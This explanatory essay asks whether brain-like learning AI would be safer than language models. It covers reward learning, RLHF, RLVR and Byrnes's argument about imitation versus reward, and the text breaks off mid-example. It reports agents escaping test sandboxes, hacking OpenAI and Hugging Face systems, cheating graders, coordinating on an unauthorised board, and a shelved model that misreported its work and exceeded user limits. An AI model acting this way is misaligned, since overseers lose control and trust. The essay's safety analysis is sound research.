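# Would brain-like learning algorithms be safer or more dangerous than current deep learning?

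## What "brain-like" and "current deep learning" mean here

Brain-like AI is a hypothetical kind of artificial intelligence that would learn and make choices as a mammal's brain does. It would be a general-purpose learner, driven by built-in rewards, that keeps learning for as long as it runs. Nobody has built one with general ability. The most capable AI systems of 2026 are large language models, which get most of their abilities from predicting text that people wrote and are then trained further by trial and error. Some researchers expect these models to grow into systems that match people at everything, while others expect an algorithm closer to the brain's to overtake them. The safety question is which kind of AI people could more easily predict, control and hold to the goals they intended.

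Researchers draw different lessons about AI safety from the human brain. It is the only known general intelligence, and most people keep promises, look after children and stop when asked. Beren Millidge, who has worked in both neuroscience and machine learning, argues in *Computational anatomy of human values* (2023) that human values are an existence proof that an intelligent general agent can follow some moral code. Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, is more pessimistic. He describes the brain as a powerful learner attached to a set of rewards. Evolution produced the human rewards, and engineers who copy the learner may give it entirely different ones. In *What’s the problem & Why work on it now?*, the opening of his series on the subject, his baseline expectation is that such a machine would have "radically nonhuman motivations".

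There is no brain-like system to test, so both sides rely on arguments about algorithms, experiments with animals and people, and the behaviour of current AI. A valid argument can still be based on a wrong idea of how the brain works, and a finding about mice or chatbots may not apply to a machine that works differently from both.

### Five things that people call brain-like

Every artificial neural network is brain-like in a weak sense. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025) recounts how Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts laid the foundation for artificial networks in 1943, when they tried to describe the nervous system by treating the neuron as a logic device that either fires or does not. Today "brain-like" has at least five separate meanings, and different claims about safety depend on each.

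| What engineers would take from the brain | What that includes | Claims that depend on it |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rules | How connections change with experience, and whether they go on changing in use | How much data the system needs; whether its goals drift |
| Architecture | Which parts exist and how they connect | How well it plans; how far people can inspect it |
| Motivation system | Built-in rewards and the circuits that apply them | Whether it cares about people, or seeks power |
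| Hardware | Spiking neurons, special chips | Energy use and cost |
| A whole brain | One particular brain, emulated in detail | Whether the copy keeps the original's values |

Arguments go wrong when they shift from one row to another. A chip that passes spikes between artificial neurons may save electricity, but it can run a program that behaves kindly or ruthlessly. Emulation is also separate, and existing work falls far short of it. Stanford's *Building AI simulations of the human brain* describes a "digital twin" of the mouse visual cortex that the neuroscientist Andreas Tolias created with the same kind of algorithm that powers language models. The twin is ordinary deep learning applied to one sensory area, and it does not include hunger, fear or affection.

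Byrnes leaves out the last two rows. He requires only that the software share the algorithmic ingredients that make people intelligent, whether its developers took them from neuroscience or reinvented them. He also expects developers to drop whatever parts of the brain's design they can. Some people without a sense of smell are highly intelligent, and some people born without a cerebellum hold jobs, as do some adults with only one hemisphere. From here on, I use "brain-like" in this narrower sense, to mean using the brain's principles of learning and motivation on any hardware.

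### Byrnes's two-part brain

Byrnes divides the brain by how each part gets its contents. His learning subsystem includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum and cerebellum. It learns from scratch, meaning that its connections hold almost no useful knowledge at birth, like those of an untrained neural network, and are filled in by experience. In *My computational framework for the brain*, an earlier statement of the view, he claims that all parts of the neocortex run roughly the same generic learning algorithm. The size of the human genome lends this some support, since its 3 billion or so base pairs are too few to specify each of an adult brain's roughly 100 trillion synapses individually. The genome could still encode compact rules that produce a good deal of innate structure.

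The second part, the steering subsystem, centres on the hypothalamus and brainstem and is largely innate. It contains reflexes and drives, which are built-in rewards such as hunger, pain or pleasure in approval. It also has its own senses. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, an AI researcher's account of the theory, gives the example of the superior colliculus, a mostly innate visual system that detects motion, faces and threats before the cortex has finished processing the scene.

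The two parts work in a loop. Suppose that a hungry person at a desk thinks of walking to the bakery:

1. The cortex forms the thought, which combines an action, a forecast and a rough plan. What the person sees and already knows limits the thoughts available.
2. Predictor circuits, which Byrnes places mainly in the striatum, estimate how the steering subsystem is about to react to this thought. One predicts a sweet taste, another a flinch, another how good the thought is overall.
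3. The steering subsystem combines these estimates with its own information, such as the level of hunger, and issues a verdict.
4. After a good verdict the thought stays and begins to move the muscles. After a bad one the cortex drops it and forms another.
5. Later events correct the predictors, and the cortex becomes likelier to produce thoughts that earn good verdicts.

The predictors connect concepts learned during life to innate circuits. For example, a person may feel shame after a blunder in front of a scientist she admires, even though no gene can contain the concept "scientist". The predictors make this connection by learning which patterns in the cortex come before which innate reactions.

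In machine learning terms, this resembles actor-critic, model-based reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning (RL) means learning to act in ways that bring more of a numerical reward. The actor proposes what to do, the critic estimates how much reward a situation or plan will bring, and the world-model predicts the results of actions not yet tried. DeepMind's MuZero belongs to this broad family. It learned chess, Go and video games by building a model of each game and searching ahead in it. Byrnes thinks the safety problems of brain-like AI overlap substantially with those of this family and hardly at all with those of language models. He points out that if MuZero's reward function always returned zero, the program would make random moves forever and never start pursuing justice. He infers that people's compassion and fairness must also come, directly or indirectly, from some innate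 reward.

The evidence that brains use a model to plan is fairly strong. *Neural signatures of model-based and model-free reinforcement learning* recorded single neurons in four brain regions of non-human primates, and a reviewer of the paper found clear evidence that the anterior cingulate cortex and the caudate (a part of the striatum) encode model-based information more strongly than the other two regions. This finding fits Byrnes's account and most rival accounts equally well.

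*Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, offers newer and more specific support for the division into two subsystems. It draws on recent cell atlases of the whole mouse brain, which show the greatest variety of neuron types in the hypothalamus, the brainstem and neighbouring deep structures, while the cortex, striatum and cerebellum mostly repeat the same types. The preprint proposes that this is because a learning machine grows by copying a standard module, whereas each innate behaviour needs its own circuitry. Swallowing, for example, requires the brainstem to coordinate dozens of muscles with breathing. The preprint also collects cases in which electrical stimulation of the human midbrain or hypothalamus caused despair, shame or extreme generosity.

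All of this fits Byrnes's view, but the preprint sorts the data into his two categories from the start, so it is more an interpretation of the atlases in his terms than an independent test. Having few cell types also doesn't show that the cortex is blank at birth, because innate knowledge could lie in how the cells connect.

Many researchers have long held that the cortex has innate structure and does not learn from scratch. Evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker reject the idea of a general-purpose cortex and argue that natural selection built specialised modules into the mind, for language or for detecting cheats. Others speak of "evolutionary pretraining", meaning that the cortex starts life like a network that has already had its first round of training. Evidence for innate structure includes the early abilities of infants and the fact that faces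 and language occupy roughly the same patches of cortex in most people. Defenders of learning from scratch can answer that the brainstem supplies the early abilities, and that similar inputs arriving by similar routes will produce similar maps. No experiment has settled the matter.

This disagreement matters a great deal for safety. If Byrnes is right, the reward function would be the one decisive place where developers determine what a brain-like AI comes to care about. If the modular view is right, part of human decency may depend on the wiring of the cortex itself, and engineers who copied both the general learning algorithm and the drives would still miss some of it.

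### How a language model of 2026 learns

Language models are trained in stages, and they learn most of what they know in the first, called pretraining. Developers feed a network enormous amounts of text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program then computes a penalty, −ln p, where p is the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is 0.69 if p is 0.5 and 4.6 if p is 0.01. Backpropagation calculates how each of the network's weights, the adjustable strengths of its connections, contributed to the penalty, and the program adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it. After trillions of tokens, the model can continue almost any text the way people who write that kind of text would. This is imitative learning, because the model has not yet acted on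 anything and received a reward.

A model fresh from pretraining continues documents, and it does not reliably answer questions. Developers usually fine-tune it on examples of good answers, which is imitation again, and then turn to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters compare pairs of answers, and a separate network, the preference model, learns to give each answer a score r. In the standard version the scores must fit the raters' choices according to this formula:

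P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula gives a 73% chance that a rater prefers A. The preference model then serves as the reward function. The language model writes answers, the preference model scores them, and an RL algorithm adjusts the language model's weights to make higher-scoring answers more likely. Developers commonly subtract a penalty from the score when the model moves far from its earlier version, which keeps its output close to the human text it was trained on.

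The remaining stage, reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), replaces the raters with a program that checks the outcome, for example by running software tests or comparing the model's answer to a mathematics problem with the known one. Suppose a model makes sixteen attempts at a coding task and four pass. If the reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, the average is 0.25. One common method makes the four successes more likely in proportion to 0.75, their margin above the average, and the twelve failures less likely in proportion to 0.25, their margin below it. Because the program checks only the result, not how the model reached it, this stage moves language models somewhat closer to the kind of agent Byrnes has in mind.

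After training, the weights mostly stay fixed. A conversation, a file of notes or a retrieved document can change what the model does by becoming part of the text it continues, but it doesn't change the weights. To do that, developers train a new version, which they can test before release. According to Asterisk, the knowledge stored in present models is fixed once training ends, while a brain-like learner would keep updating its world-model. A preference model provides rewards during training and normally isn't used in a customer's conversation, whereas in Byrnes's model of the brain, the drives and the critic evaluate every thought throughout the animal's life.

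### Predictability, controllability and goal stability

"Safer" is too loose a word for comparing two such different machines, so three narrower properties will stand in for it.

Predictability is how accurately people who know a system's design and training can forecast its behaviour in situations that are new to it. Forecasters measure it by writing down their predictions before a trial and scoring them afterwards. Predictions about outcomes and methods need separate scores, because anyone can predict that a strong chess program will beat a beginner but hardly anyone could predict its moves.

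Controllability is the degree to which operators can stop, correct or retrain a system, even when this interferes with its task. A tester can interrupt the system partway through a task, or tell it that its instructions will change, and count how often it complies. In some trials, the system should have evidence that nobody is watching.

Goal stability is the degree to which a system keeps pursuing the same goals after it learns more, enters a new environment, or gains power. Testers can measure it by giving the system the same set of choices at intervals and checking how much its decisions change. High stability is desirable only if the original goal was right. If a stable system has a wrong goal, its operators will depend on controllability to change it.

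The worry about control rests largely on instrumental convergence, the tendency of very different long-term goals to favour the same means. Someone who wants to sail round the world and someone who wants to put three children through university will both save money, protect their savings and look after their health. Even without hatred or a fear of death, an AI with almost any long-term goal would have similar reasons to gather resources and avoid being switched off, since it can't pursue its goal while it is off.

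How strongly a reward-driven system seeks power depends on what it cares about. Byrnes attributes power-seeking to consequentialist preferences, which concern how the world ends up, especially weeks or years from now. A preference about how to act along the way, such as wanting to be honest in this conversation, gives no comparable reason to seek power. People have both kinds, and Byrnes thinks brain-like AI could too, though nobody yet knows how to build it that way. The same concern applies to language models, since developers increasingly train them to finish long tasks.

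### Are the two kinds of system already alike?

The comparison assumes that brain-like learning and current deep learning are distinct, which Millidge disputes. In *Computational anatomy of human values*, he describes recent progress in deep learning as building artificial cortices, large networks that learn to represent the world by predicting vast amounts of data. He argues that the sensory and linguistic parts of the cortex use essentially the same strategy. Present systems mostly lack equivalents of the brain's other parts. He assigns a simpler kind of reinforcement learning to the basal ganglia, deep structures that include the striatum, and a more flexible kind to the prefrontal cortex. He compares the prefrontal cortex to a controller that learns through reward how to prompt a language model, step by step, until a long task is done. He calls the account speculative and almost certainly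 wrong in many details.

Measurements give him some support. Slashdot's *How Much Do AI Models Resemble a Brain?* summarises work from the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology, MIT and Georgia Tech that revisited an earlier finding that signals inside language models correlate strongly with activity in the human language network, the region that processes language. But this correlation shows only that the two systems represent language in similar ways. Any good predictor of sentences has to pick up many of the same regularities, however it is built. The correlation is also not evidence about motives.

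Deep networks and brains plainly work by different mechanisms. Antikythera's *Ourselves* lists the usual objections to comparing the two: real neurons communicate in spikes, backpropagation is not biologically plausible, and deep networks may have hundreds of layers, while the brain has only a few. However, The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, reports that many scientists think these details may not matter, because deep networks produce humanlike output despite the differences.

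A more damaging objection is that every area of the cortex, high or low in the hierarchy, exchanges signals directly with subcortical regions (Suzuki, Pennartz and Aru, *How deep is the brain?*, 2023). If so, the cortex is not a self-contained deep network with a motivation system attached at one end, and "a language model is a cortex" leaves out part of the cortex's own wiring. Millidge's *How to evolve a brain* (2022) describes a related problem. Brain regions have trouble translating one another's internal codes, especially at the border between cortex and subcortex, where a single backpropagation-like signal probably cannot train both sides together. Engineers have more freedom than evolution had and might train the whole system at once, but the missing part may still be harder to add than the phrase "only the subcortex" suggests.

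Byrnes rejects equating the two for another reason. He thinks the cortex runs a learning algorithm nobody has discovered yet, which produces thoughts that combine immediate actions, forecasts and flexible plans. He finds this way of combining them mostly or totally absent from today's popular models. His argument is the weaker one here, because the abilities of language models have grown quickly and an undiscovered algorithm is hard to compare with anything.

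If Millidge is even partly right, current deep learning and brain-like AI are two ends of a scale, and developers can move toward the brain-like end by adding more reinforcement learning, a critic that stays active in use, and weights that keep changing. Methods for inspecting language models would have a fair chance of working on the cortical part of a brain-like system. Developers could also make the move in small commercial steps, without anyone deciding to build a brain-like machine.

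Whether the move is dangerous would then depend on where adult human values come from. Millidge thinks they are mostly linguistic concepts, learned from culture and only loosely tied to innate drives. If so, a language model already contains many of these concepts, and a reward-driven controller could learn to use them to guide its actions. Byrnes thinks values come from the reward function. If so, the same text would teach the machine very well what people care about but wouldn't give it a reason to care about those things itself.

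## Behaviour learned by imitation and behaviour learned by reward

Byrnes's main reason for thinking brain-like AI the more dangerous kind concerns how an AI becomes good at anything. Suppose an AI writes a line that turns out to be a useful step in a hard proof. Random output almost never helps with anything difficult, so some process must have picked that line out of an enormous number of useless ones. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), the essay where he sets out the argument most fully, Byrnes asks what the process was. A language model writes the line, he says, because people write such lines in similar circumstances. A brain-like agent writes it because the line belongs to a plan that it wants to carry out, and its present and past rewards explain why it wants to. (Plans can be small. Moving an arm to scratch an itch counts as one.)

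He restated the claim in February 2026 in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person. He argues that only two explanations of impressive competence work in practice, imitative learning and consequentialism. Consequentialism here means searching for actions that bring about preferred outcomes, which covers both RL and planning with a world-model. A "ruthless" AI, in his sense, would lie, cheat or steal whenever it gained by doing so, and would not care whether people lived or died. He expects consequentialism to produce ruthless AI by default, but he doesn't expect this of imitation, because the people a language model imitates are mostly not ruthless.

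### How pretraining turns text into behaviour

If a pretrained model gives "sorry" a high probability as the next token, it will usually write "sorry". Its prediction that a person would apologise becomes an apology, without the model needing a reason to apologise. Byrnes calls this "the magical transmutation of observations into behavior" and thinks the brain does nothing like it.

A person listening to a friend predicts sounds. To say the same words, she has to send commands to her larynx and tongue, and no simple rule converts predicted sounds into those commands. She also has to want to say the words. Byrnes points out that people copy selectively: a teenager may take up skateboarding when someone he admires does it, and avoid it when someone he despises does. A freshly pretrained model does not select in this way and will continue the writing of either person.

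A model that learns to imitate human writing also picks up human habits. To explain algebra as a patient teacher does, it has to reproduce the teacher's patience, because the patience shapes the explanation. Byrnes thinks this is why developers have found it so easy to get language models to behave helpfully and honestly.

He admits the inheritance is imperfect. Much of the training text is fiction or raw data, which is a poor record of how people behave. Models also generalise in ways that people don't. Users get models to break their rules with odd prompts known as jailbreaks, and Microsoft's Bing chatbot made death threats soon after its launch in 2023.

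### The man in the queue

To explain what is missing from an agent that learns only from reward, Byrnes imagines someone with no social drives who sees a man standing in a queue. The observer learns that the queue exists, that the man gets an ice cream after a few minutes, and that nobody minds. These facts show the observer how to get ice cream, but they give no reason to join the queue unless the observer already likes it.

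Most people would react in other ways too. They might feel sorry for Ahmed if he looked sad, or think less of the queue because he was in it. Byrnes attributes these reactions to innate social drives, which make other people's conduct attractive or unattractive in itself. He argues that an agent without these drives would treat people like any other complicated part of its surroundings, as something to predict and use.

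Understanding people better would not fill the gap. A hunter, for example, predicts what a deer will do in order to shoot it. Byrnes also mentions psychologists who tried to teach psychopaths to care about others and only made them better at faking empathy. His source is a popular book by the journalist Jon Ronson, so this is more an illustration than a research finding.

If cooperation serves a brain-like agent's interests in 95% of the situations it meets, Byrnes expects the agent to cooperate in those and to defect in the other 5% once it can tell them apart. A language model's training text includes many people who stay honest when lying would benefit them, and the model can copy that behaviour too. The prediction for the brain-like agent assumes that it learns quite precisely where its rewards come from. An agent that learns this less precisely might keep cooperating out of habit in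 the other 5%.

If Byrnes is right, friendly behaviour is also weaker evidence of good intentions in a brain-like agent without social drives than in a language model. People usually infer that someone who behaves kindly has no sinister plan, and they are right to, because nearly everyone has social drives. Byrnes accepts the same inference for a language model whose outputs derive from human ones. He rejects it for a brain-like agent without such drives, because acting kindly would be useful to the agent whatever its motives. Testers would then learn very little from watching such a system behave well, so it would be much harder to predict than a language model of equal ability.

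The evidence for this comes mostly from older RL agents. Byrnes cites the experience of researchers in the 2010s, whose agents exploited any loophole that raised their score, a failure known as specification gaming. One program paused a game of Tetris indefinitely so that it could not lose. Such cases support the claim that learning from reward doesn't by itself make an agent decent. But a Tetris program has no contact with people, so these cases are weak evidence about what a general agent might learn from years among them.

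### How much comes from pretraining

Byrnes attributes 99% of a language model's competence to imitation. He illustrates this with a difficult mathematical proof, using figures he calls somewhat made up. An untrained network would produce a correct proof with a probability of 10^−50. That probability rises to 0.1% after pretraining, 1% after RLHF, and 30% after RLVR.

To compare the stages, one can count the doublings. Each doubling of the chance of success is one bit, so a stage contributes

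bits gained = log₂(chance after the stage ÷ chance before it)

Pretraining multiplies the chance by 10^47, which is about 156 doublings. The full count is as follows.

| Stage | Chance of a correct proof afterwards | Bits gained | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 0.1% | 156.1 | 95% |
| RLHF | 1% | 3.3 | 2% |
| RLVR | 30% | 4.9 | 3% |

His own figures therefore give 95%, not 99%. But the starting probability is arbitrary, and a starting chance of about 10^−248 would make the share 99%. That value is no less reasonable than 10^−50, since an untrained network with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives any particular text of 50 tokens a chance of about 10^−250.

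A weakness of the measure is that the share changes so easily. The longer the answer, the more bits the measure credits to pretraining, and most of those bits are for writing coherent mathematics instead of gibberish. Someone who only wanted correct proofs could draw the opposite conclusion from the same figures, because the model fails 999 times in 1,000 before any RL, and RL raises its success rate 300-fold.

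Some measurements support Byrnes's view. In a 2026 interview with Liron Shapira, host of the podcast Doom Debates, he cites a paper which found that, given a thousand attempts, a model without RLVR usually reaches the answer that the RLVR-trained model gets on its first. Picking one attempt out of a thousand takes about ten bits of information. He also explains that comparing computing budgets is misleading, because a single pass or fail at the end of a long task carries much less information than a correction at every token. The same amount of computing therefore changes the weights far less in RLVR than in pretraining.

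He warns that researchers outside the big companies may not know the best current methods. A commenter on his February 2026 post adds that RL takes up a growing share of training, so findings from earlier models may soon be out of date. The ten-bit figure is best read as describing the models in that paper.

The count can show where a model's abilities came from, and Byrnes is probably right about that for the models he was discussing. It is much weaker evidence about motives. The two RL stages in his example add up to 8.2 bits, enough to make something about 300 times more likely. Suppose pretraining leaves a model with a 1-in-300 tendency to fake its results when it can't get real ones. If RL favoured that tendency, 8 bits would be enough to make it the normal response. In some cases one bit is enough, since a misplaced minus sign turns a goal into its opposite. A model could therefore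 get nearly all its knowledge from human text and still have aims that few of the writers shared.

### What more reinforcement learning does to honesty

Byrnes himself expects RLVR to erode the benefit of imitation. He divides a pretrained model's behaviour into three kinds. As an illustration, suppose that of every 100 answers, 50 are kind and would stay kind whatever happened, 5 are kind but would give way to betrayal if a good opportunity arose, and 45 are rude or incoherent.

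1. RLHF removes the rude and incoherent answers. Raters can't distinguish the two kinds of kindness, so both grow, and the ratio between them stays at 10 to 1. Users now meet a model that nearly always seems nice.
2. RLVR selects for results. Suppose that on some task the honest approach passes the check 20% of the time, and the approach that is willing to cheat passes 60% of the time.
3. If each round of training multiplies each kind's share in proportion to its pass rate, the ratio goes from 10:1 to 10:3, then 10:9, then 10:27. After three rounds most of the behaviour comes from the kind that will cheat.

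By the same arithmetic, the ratio stays at 10 to 1 if developers fix the check so that cheating passes no more often than honest work, and it improves if cheating reliably loses marks. In this model, RLVR harms honesty only by rewarding cheating.

Byrnes partly accepts this. He describes RLVR as trading trustworthiness for competence, and he expects better training tasks to reduce how much trustworthiness is lost for a given gain in competence. In 2025 he cited heavy users who found that the newer "reasoning" models lied and cheated more than earlier ones, and admissions by Anthropic and OpenAI that some of their training tasks had contained exploitable errors. By the time of Shapira's interview, he thought the companies had learned to limit these problems since early models such as OpenAI's o3.

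He doubts that the disadvantage can be eliminated entirely. Because of instrumental convergence, an AI with almost any task would gain from secretly acquiring resources and making copies of itself, and fixing a particular test doesn't change that. This stronger form of his prediction is harder to check because a model has to be quite capable before it can use such a strategy.

### The evidence from 2026

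In July 2026, during internal tests of hacking ability, OpenAI models got round the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says cheating was a main cause, because the agents were looking for solutions to their assigned tasks.

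OpenAI staff reviewed a training run that had contributed to the model mainly responsible for the cheating, and found that elaborate attempts to cheat, such as searches for hidden files or evaluation code, had become more frequent. Training then reinforced this behaviour, a process close to the one Byrnes describes, and OpenAI says this may have contributed to what the model did in July.

The agents' concern with their grader fits his account too. Many already had the answer the test required, but they believed the grader would also check how they had found it. Their reasoning about this check kept many of them working on the intrusion for days. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so this work did not raise their scores.

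There were other causes too. OpenAI ran the tests with fewer safeguards than its public products have. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any of its models, and these accounted for 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on an unauthorised message board. The agents rarely gave up, even when a task looked impossible. OpenAI believes that they began to communicate without permission because their training in teamwork carried over to settings where they should have worked alone.

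Some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began to collect access and information for the group, which fits Byrnes's picture less well. An agent that cared only about its own reward would help the group only if it expected something in return. The behaviour could come from training in teams, from human text in which people help their colleagues, or from a calculation that the group's success would benefit everyone in it. OpenAI's account doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

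No one independent has confirmed OpenAI's account of the causes either. For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt examined the agents' conduct on site at OpenAI. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which tests AI systems, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of the AI safety group Redwood Research. Their investigation did not cover the earlier incidents in training or the claims in OpenAI's report. According to The Decoder, METR has since called for independent inquiries into root causes, including whether particular RL runs reinforced the misbehaviour. The problem did extend beyond one test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several earlier signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments.

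The second case is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI planned to release in October 2026 but shelved in September. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model was better than its predecessor at finishing complex tasks, but worse at staying within users' limits and less reliable in describing what it had done. The company had made progress against "model laziness", which means stopping before a job is complete. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that in safety and alignment "there's a trade-off".

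OpenAI has not established what went wrong, though it sounds like Byrnes's exchange rate. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* says the company will look for the root cause, keep the same base model for later versions, and use RL that rewards the correct behaviour. OpenAI may be keeping the base model because it suspects that the fault arose later in training. The plan also implies that the company expects RL to repair the fault, whether or not RL caused it.

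Tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute suggest that OpenAI's newer models are more likely to complete unauthorised attacks on outside software. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that GPT-5.5 did so in 0% of simulated trials (in a smaller set of tests), GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and GPT-6 Astra, the model underlying GPT-6.1 Astra, in 29.2%. GPT-6 Astra sometimes reasoned that an action was out of bounds and took it anyway. The institute ran these tests without OpenAI's usual safeguards, and it noted that the model may have behaved differently if it recognised the simulation. Completing an attack also takes skill, so part of the rise may reflect greater ability rather than greater willingness.

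Together, these cases make it hard to believe that human habits from pretraining will survive no matter how much later training a model gets. They don't show that RLVR weakened those habits, since each new model differed from the last in several ways at once, and all the cases come from one company.

A cleaner experiment would train copies of one pretrained model with different amounts of RLVR, using checks that can be cheated for some copies and checks that can't for others, then compare the copies' honesty at equal levels of skill. If honesty fell only in the copies trained with cheatable checks, better checks would be the remedy. If it fell in both groups, that would support Byrnes's stronger prediction.

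### Friendly models and human imitators

Shapira is a pessimist about AI, but using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, shifted his view slightly. He had thought it would be hard to get an AI to make a cup of coffee without it pursuing the task to extremes. Instead, Claude Code worked for a while, did what he asked, and stopped to wait for the next instruction. It became far more capable within months and stayed just as cooperative.

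Byrnes replies that Claude's niceness is not evidence either way about future AI that works differently. This is consistent, but it weakens his own case. If friendly language models are not evidence about brain-like AI, then neither are the incidents of 2026. Those incidents can support only his secondary claim, that language models become more dangerous as RL shapes more of their behaviour. Shapira's observation is also limited, since ordinary programming requests rarely resemble an impossible task with a grader that can be fooled.

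A commenter on the February 2026 post argues for optimism in more detail. Developers can deliberately train a model's character and keep doing so while it learns to pursue goals. People often interpret new experiences in light of the values they already hold, which tends to reinforce those values, and a model that starts out decent might do the same. The commenter puts the chance of getting nice AIs this way at over 50%, but is less confident about superintelligence. Byrnes doubts this would work for systems that keep learning without limit, because he expects their original character to become ever more diluted.

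The same commenter questions whether imitation and consequentialism are the only options, since people also learn from random events that surprise them, which seems to be neither. Byrnes could reasonably answer that surprise improves a person's picture of the world but doesn't determine what they do about it. It is harder for Byrnes to answer the point that people are also consequentialists in his sense, and a language model imitates their planning along with everything else. Another commenter asks whether a model could learn to pursue distant goals by copying people who pursue them within moral limits. If it could, it would learn some human restraint along with consequentialist competence.

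Critics also challenge Byrnes's account of people. Children pick up grammar, accents and assumptions about the world with no obvious reward, and the psychologist Cecilia Heyes has argued that people absorb many of their ways of thinking from their culture. If people pick up kindness in the same way, an agent might acquire it just by growing up among kind people.

Byrnes responds that kindness is different from an assumption. People in every culture know that they could lie, and whether they do depends on what they want. He also thinks that the desire to copy admired people is itself an innate drive, so there may be a reward inside the brain even when none is visible. That reply is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because any copying can count as rewarded if the reward may be internal and unconscious. To test the theory, someone would have to identify the reward signal independently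 of the copying and show that children stop copying when the signal is absent.

### Combining imitation with reward

Byrnes says that brain-like AI would involve no imitative learning. That is true of the brain as he describes it, but engineers could depart from the brain by letting a language model propose actions and a reward-trained part, much like the controller in Millidge's account, choose among them. Ryan Greenblatt, replying to *Foom & Doom 2*, expects roughly this. If systems like MuZero return, he thinks developers will probably build language models into them, and that human feedback and methods of inspection and control will carry over. He agrees that the two kinds of system can differ greatly in safety.

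At first, such a hybrid would choose mostly among human behaviours, which would rule out many strange plans. But it could still favour the worst of those behaviours, since people also write about fraud and blackmail. And as the agent learned from its own results, it would find actions that no person had suggested.

Shapira compares the hybrid to a car with a friendly driver trained by imitation and a powerful engine trained by reward. He sees two problems with relying on the driver. Someone else could copy the engine without the driver, and the engine could become too fast and complicated for the driver to control. Byrnes expects there would be no good drivers at all once AIs become powerful enough.

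Computer Go shows that combining imitation with reward works, but also that developers may have reasons to abandon the combination. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, learned first from records of human games and then by playing against itself. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started from random play, used no human games, and beat the 2016 version 100 games to none. A program can score a finished game of Go instantly and perfectly, but there is no such way to score running a company or a laboratory. Human examples should stay valuable for longer in that work, and developers would have a commercial reason to keep using them.

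## How a learned reward model shapes what an agent wants

An agent that learns from reward has to choose each action before the reward for it arrives, so it needs to estimate that reward. In actor-critic learning, the family in which Byrnes places the brain, a critic (also called a "value function" or "learned reward model") makes this estimate. In practice, such an agent wants whatever its critic rates highly, which may not be what its reward function would reward.

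### How the critic learns

The parts work together in a loop:

1. The world-model proposes a plan and predicts what would follow.
2. The critic scores the predicted result.
3. The agent carries out the plan if it scores better than the alternatives.
4. The reward function scores what actually happened.
5. A learning rule compares this score with the critic's estimate and corrects the critic.

The standard rule for the last step is the temporal-difference update:

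V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here s is the situation the agent was in, and s′ is the one it reached next. V(s) is the critic's estimate of all future reward starting from s, and r is the reward the agent received on the way to s′. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The learning rate α, also between 0 and 1, sets how far a single experience moves the estimate. The arrow means the result on the right replaces the old V(s).

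The part in square brackets is the prediction error, which is what the agent received plus what it now expects, minus what it expected before. Suppose a delivery robot values a corridor at 0.5. It goes down the corridor, receives no reward, and reaches a door that it values at 1. If γ is 0.9 and α is 0.1, the error is 0 + 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, and the value of the corridor rises to 0.54. The value rises without any reward because the corridor led to something the robot already valued. Over many repetitions, value spreads backwards from rewards to the events that come before them.

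### Dopamine and prediction errors

Brains seem to compute something similar. *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) compared this rule with recordings of dopamine neurons in monkeys that received fruit juice after a signal. If the juice is worth 1 and there is no discounting, the rule matches the recordings at each point.

| What happens | Prediction error | Dopamine neurons |
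|---|---|---|
| Juice arrives without warning | 1 + 0 − 0 = 1 | Burst of firing |
| After training, the signal appears | 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 | Burst of firing |
| The juice follows as expected | 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 | Little change |
| The juice fails to come | 0 + 0 − 1 = −1 | Firing drops below its usual rate |

Later work has complicated this picture. Berridge and Robinson (1998), in *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, reviewed the evidence and added a study of animals that had lost most of their dopamine. They proposed that dopamine makes rewards attractive, an effect they call "wanting", and concluded that it is not responsible for the pleasure of a reward or for learning about it. Dabney and colleagues (2020), in *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning*, found that some dopamine neurons in mice behave as if they expected more reward than others, so the neurons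 together represent a range of possible rewards. Jeong and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, argue that dopamine in mice better fits a different rule, in which the animal looks back from a reward to find its likely cause.

The formula is therefore a good first approximation to what the brain does, but a brain-like AI might use another rule. The safety problem in the next example arises whenever an agent judges new plans with a critic that it trained on old ones, whatever the exact formula.

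### A cleaning agent that prefers forgery

Imagine a cleaning agent that receives a reward of 1 whenever it finishes a room. Its critic takes account of two features of the result. Tidiness is 1 for a tidy room and 0 for an untidy one. The customer's rating is 2 if it is high and 0 if there is none. During training, every finished room is tidy and gets a high rating. The critic multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results:

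V = (tidiness weight × tidiness) + (rating weight × rating)

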